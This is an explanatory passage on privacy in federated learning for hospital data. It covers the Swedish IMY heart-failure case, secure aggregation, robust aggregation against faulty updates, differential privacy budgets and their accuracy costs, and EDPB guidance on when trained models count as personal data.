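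### The Swedish hospitals that stopped

In autumn 2022, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They asked the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, for guidance. IMY found that each provider seemed to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. It also found that combining the results would disclose personal data to the other provider, because either could use membership inference or a related attack to extract some of that data. Extraction would be possible, "albeit cumbersome". Patient data are generally secret under Swedish law, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied.

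A hospital's contribution is most exposed when the federation has only two members. If two hospitals with equal numbers of patients average their values for a parameter and get 0.4, the one that sent 0.5 can work out that the other sent 0.3. With 20 hospitals, it could work out only the combined contribution of the other 19. IMY therefore warned against applying its conclusion to other forms of federated learning.

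The partners did not extend the project, and Valadi and colleagues present it as a useful system that was lost because of uncertainty about the risk. They have a point, since the finding concerned what a determined hospital could do, not what either hospital was likely to do. But IMY had to apply the law to two named hospitals, and nobody had yet shown that the risk was insignificant. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to such techniques, provided that projects assess their specific risks.

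### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single hospital's update. Suppose one hospital's change to a parameter is 5 and the other's is 7. They agree on a secret random number r. The first sends 5 + r, the second sends 7 − r, and the server adds them:

(5 + r) + (7 − r) = 12

If r is 831, the server receives 836 and −824, and learns only that the total is 12. The software picks r from a very large range and makes totals wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so a masked number reveals nothing about the original. The hospitals use a new r for every parameter in every round. They derive these numbers from a shared key, which they agree on using public-key cryptography, so the server can relay their messages without learning the key.

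With more hospitals, each pair shares its own random numbers, which one hospital adds to its values and the other subtracts. If a hospital's connection fails during a round, its partners' numbers no longer cancel. The usual protocols therefore have each hospital split its secrets among the others in advance, so that a large enough group of them can remove the leftover numbers. To weight the average, each hospital multiplies its values by its number of patients before masking them.

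Homomorphic encryption can do the same job, because the server only has to add encrypted numbers, which takes far less computing than training a model in encrypted form. In *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, Brännvall, Linge and Östman tested it alongside differential privacy on textbook models, in response to IMY's findings.

Neither method would have fully solved the Swedish problem. Secure aggregation protects the two hospitals from the server but not from each other. If one sends 5 and the other sends 7, the first can subtract its 5 from the total of 12 to learn the other's number. In a larger federation, a hospital's update is exposed only if all the others combine what they know. A dishonest server could expose it in the same way by enrolling fake hospitals whose updates it already knows, so real hospitals need a way to check who else is taking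 part.

The total can still reveal something about a patient if few people contributed to it, and the final model can still memorise records. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), from another Swedish project, calls for guidelines because the masked partial results may legally count as encrypted personal data.

### Corrupted contributions

A hospital can damage the shared model, by accident or on purpose, and secure aggregation makes this harder to notice. Suppose four hospitals send values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 50 for one parameter, and a software fault caused the 50. The average is about 12.9, which could ruin the model. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 0.55.

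The researchers who tested the four-centre MRI model use this median method against a centre that adds noise to its own training data. Another defence gives less weight to updates that lie far from the rest. *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks* describes a test of this second defence on chest X-rays and skin images with ten sites. The defence outperformed other methods with up to half the sites sending faulty updates.

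Both defences require the server to see each hospital's own value. Under secure aggregation the server would see only the total, 51.5, and could not tell which hospital had caused the problem. Cryptographers have partial solutions. A hospital can prove that its hidden value lies within an agreed range, which would exclude the 50. The server can also add up the updates in overlapping groups of hospitals and test the group totals, though smaller groups hide each hospital's update less well.

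A careful attacker would stay within the range, but could still send slightly wrong values in every round or train the model to overlook tumours in images that carry a particular mark. Published attacks of this kind often do much less harm under realistic conditions, according to earlier work that Valadi and colleagues cite. Hospitals under contract with one another are also more likely to make mistakes than to commit sabotage. FeTS, the brain tumour project, did not find wrongly drawn outlines at one site until training had ended.

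These defences against faulty hospitals can also make the model worse for a minority of patients. A hospital whose patients differ from those elsewhere sends unusual updates for legitimate reasons, but taking the median discards unusual values. The coordinator could instead ask the hospital to investigate before excluding its updates, which takes longer but does not penalise the hospital for treating different people.

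### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the updates and the final model can reveal about any one person. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The results must be almost as likely without any one person's record as with it. The privacy budget is written ε (epsilon), and a smaller budget means stronger protection. A second parameter, δ (delta), allows for a very small chance that the guarantee fails, and researchers usually set it well below one divided by the number of patients.

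The budget sets a ceiling on the success of membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a woman's record was in the training data, so his odds are 1 to 1. Leaving δ aside, the result he sees is at most e^ε times as likely if her record was there as if it was not. Bayes' rule multiplies his odds by that ratio, so they become at most e^ε to 1, and his certainty is at most

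e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

Under differential privacy, the privacy budget limits how sure an attacker can become that a patient's record was used in training. If the attacker starts out 50% sure, a budget of 1 lets that rise to at most 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or about 73%. A budget of 8 raises the limit to 2,981 ÷ 2,982, or more than 99.9%. The limit is lower if the attacker starts out less sure.

| Privacy budget (ε) | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
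|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These ceilings apply to an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power. Real attackers know less, so a model with a budget of 8 may resist every known attack. But the guarantee is very weak at that level, so a hospital that uses such a budget is in practice relying on the results of attack tests.

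The protection a privacy budget gives also depends on what counts as one record. In the DEEP.PISTE screening cohort, women had about three examinations on average, with four images each. If the software protects each image with a budget of 1, the guarantee for a woman with 13 images could be as weak as one with a budget of 13. Developers should therefore set the budget per patient.

Differential privacy software usually calculates each patient's effect on the parameters, shrinks any effect above a fixed limit, and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The noise is the same size however many patients there are. If the limit is 1 and the noise is typically about 1, the noise is tiny beside the combined effect of 1,000 patients, which can reach 1,000, but it could be a tenth or more of the combined effect of ten.

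In a federation, the server can add the noise, but then it must see the exact updates. Hospitals can add it themselves, which usually takes more noise in total. It works better to have the hospitals add the noise and let the server see only the sum of their updates. If four hospitals each add noise half as large as necessary, the noise in the sum is as large as necessary rather than twice that, because independent random errors partly cancel out.

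### What the noise costs in accuracy

A January 2026 review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, collects results from many studies. The table lists some of its results on medical images, along with the highest certainty an attacker starting from even odds could reach.

| Images | Accuracy without protection | Accuracy with protection | Budget | Attacker's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
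| Chest CT | 99.5% | 97.4% | 8 | 99.97% |
| Brain MRI | 88% | 78% | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| Skin photographs | 69% | 61% | 10 | 99.995% |
| Skin photographs | 69% | about 43% | 3 | 95% |
| Chest X-ray | 99% | about 90% | 0.3 | 57% |
| Tissue slides | 82% | 81% | 2.9 | 95% |
| Tissue slides | 82% | 78% | 10 | 99.995% |

The losses vary because the tasks, datasets and models differ. Performance on the tissue slides was better with the stronger protection, which should not happen if nothing else changes, so a difference of a few points in one study may be chance. The chest X-ray result is the most encouraging because it combines a meaningful guarantee with a loss of about nine points, but ten errors in every hundred images instead of one would be unacceptable for many uses.

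Privacy protection reduces accuracy less when the training dataset is larger. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024), a model trained on 193,311 chest X-rays had an average AUC of 0.87 with a privacy budget of about 7.9, compared with 0.90 without protection. Protection largely did not widen accuracy gaps between patients by age, sex or other illnesses, although accuracy seemed to fall more for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups.

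Patients who are rare in the data tend to produce large errors, and so large effects on the parameters, which the software shrinks most. Their remaining signal is then harder to distinguish from the noise added to hide individuals. This is a particular problem for rare-disease projects, because their patients are the easiest to recognise and the noise harms their models most. Such projects could train without noise, keep the updates hidden through secure aggregation, and allow only approved users to query the finished model, but no mathematical guarantee would then cover the model itself.

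Choosing a privacy budget means deciding how much diagnostic accuracy to give up for privacy, and the X-ray study calls this a matter of policy. Patients with the disease may well choose differently from an engineer or a data protection officer, and a hospital could ask them what they prefer.

### Who runs the server and keeps the model

The central server's operator sees every version of the model and can usually decide which hospitals take part, how much weight each receives and when to stop. If an American company runs the server, a CLOUD Act order could reach the updates and the model, though not the records in the hospitals. Secure aggregation would limit the exposed updates to totals across hospitals, so hospitals that use it have less reason to worry about the operator's nationality. Confidential computing could protect the server in a similar way, but hospitals would have to trust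 the chip maker.

Hospitals can also exchange updates directly, without a server, as the *TechDispatch* describes. This removes the single operator, but hospitals that don't mask their updates reveal them to other hospitals instead of to one server.

A company can be responsible for the training even if it runs no server. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. A company in Lyon that designs a study and decides what hospitals do with their mammograms could therefore share legal responsibility for the training without seeing an image.

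The GDPR does not settle who owns the resulting model. Every participating hospital normally receives a copy in each round, so a company that wants to sell the model has to rely on contracts to stop hospitals from using or sharing theirs. Hospitals need the contract just as much, to settle what they will pay for the finished product, whether independent researchers may test it, and who must correct it if it fails a group of patients. Hospitals have the most bargaining power before the first round, because their contribution is hard to remove from the model afterwards.

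### When a trained model counts as personal data

If the Lyon company sends the finished model to a hospital in Boston, the GDPR's transfer rules apply only if the model contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how to judge this. The EDPB concluded that a model is not always anonymous, even though it consists only of numbers, because training records may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and someone may be able to extract them.

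The EDPB considers a model anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of any person in the training set from the model's parameters, or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else could reasonably use. A model that has memorised the record of one woman with a rare tumour would fail this test, however well it protects the other 100,000 patients.

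The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects developers who claim that a model is anonymous to document how they chose and reduced the data, whether they used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted membership inference, reconstruction and other known attacks. The EDPB does not set a maximum privacy budget. A model that only a hospital's employees can use may need less testing than one that anybody can download, because fewer people can attack it. If the documentation does not support the claim of anonymity, a data protection authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

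The 2026 guidelines on anonymisation are still a draft, and the consultation on them ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They add another way to tell a leak from a reasonable inference, which is to compare the results of processing the data with and without a person's record. If an inference about that person works equally well both times, it comes from the population, not from their record.

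Comparing a model trained with a patient's data to one trained without it is close to the definition of differential privacy, which limits the difference for all patients at once. Without differential privacy, developers would have to retrain the model for each patient they wanted to check. That is impossible for a whole cohort, but they could do it for a sample of the patients most at risk, such as those with rare diseases.

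The EDPB's draft also affects who may receive a model. It follows *EDPS v SRB*, so whether the model is personal data for the Boston hospital depends partly on the hospital's own means of identifying patients. But if the hospital is reasonably likely to pass the model on to someone who could extract records, the EDPB would treat the model as personal data for that later transfer, and indirectly for the hospital too. A contract that forbids extraction can support technical protection but does not count as a legal prohibition. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may also have to consider whether criminals or foreign intelligence agencies could extract records.

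The safest course for the Lyon company would be to keep the model on its own servers and let the Boston hospital send scans and receive scores. The parameters would then stay in France, but the American patients' scans would be sent there. If the hospital needs its own copy of the model, the company should either show that the model is anonymous or treat the export as a transfer of personal data.

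The updates need to be assessed separately from the finished model because they may reveal more. If European hospitals sent unmasked updates to a server in Boston for 100 rounds, each round could be a transfer of personal data. If the company running the server worked on the hospitals' instructions, the data would be assessed from the hospitals' position under the draft, so the company could not argue that the updates were anonymous to it.

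The draft might, however, have helped the two Swedish hospitals, because it lets an organisation disregard illegal methods of identification unless there is concrete evidence that someone is likely to use them. Attacking the other hospital's updates to obtain patients' records would almost certainly be illegal, and both hospitals are public authorities. IMY might still have found a disclosure, but the hospitals would have had a stronger argument that the risk was insignificant.

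Anonymity also matters if one participant, say one of 20 hospitals, had no right to use its records for training. If the model still contains personal data, any hospital should make appropriate checks on how the developers obtained the data before using the model. If the developers can show that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. Regulators could still penalise the hospital that broke the law, but the patients whose records it used would have no claim under the GDPR to have the model withdrawn.
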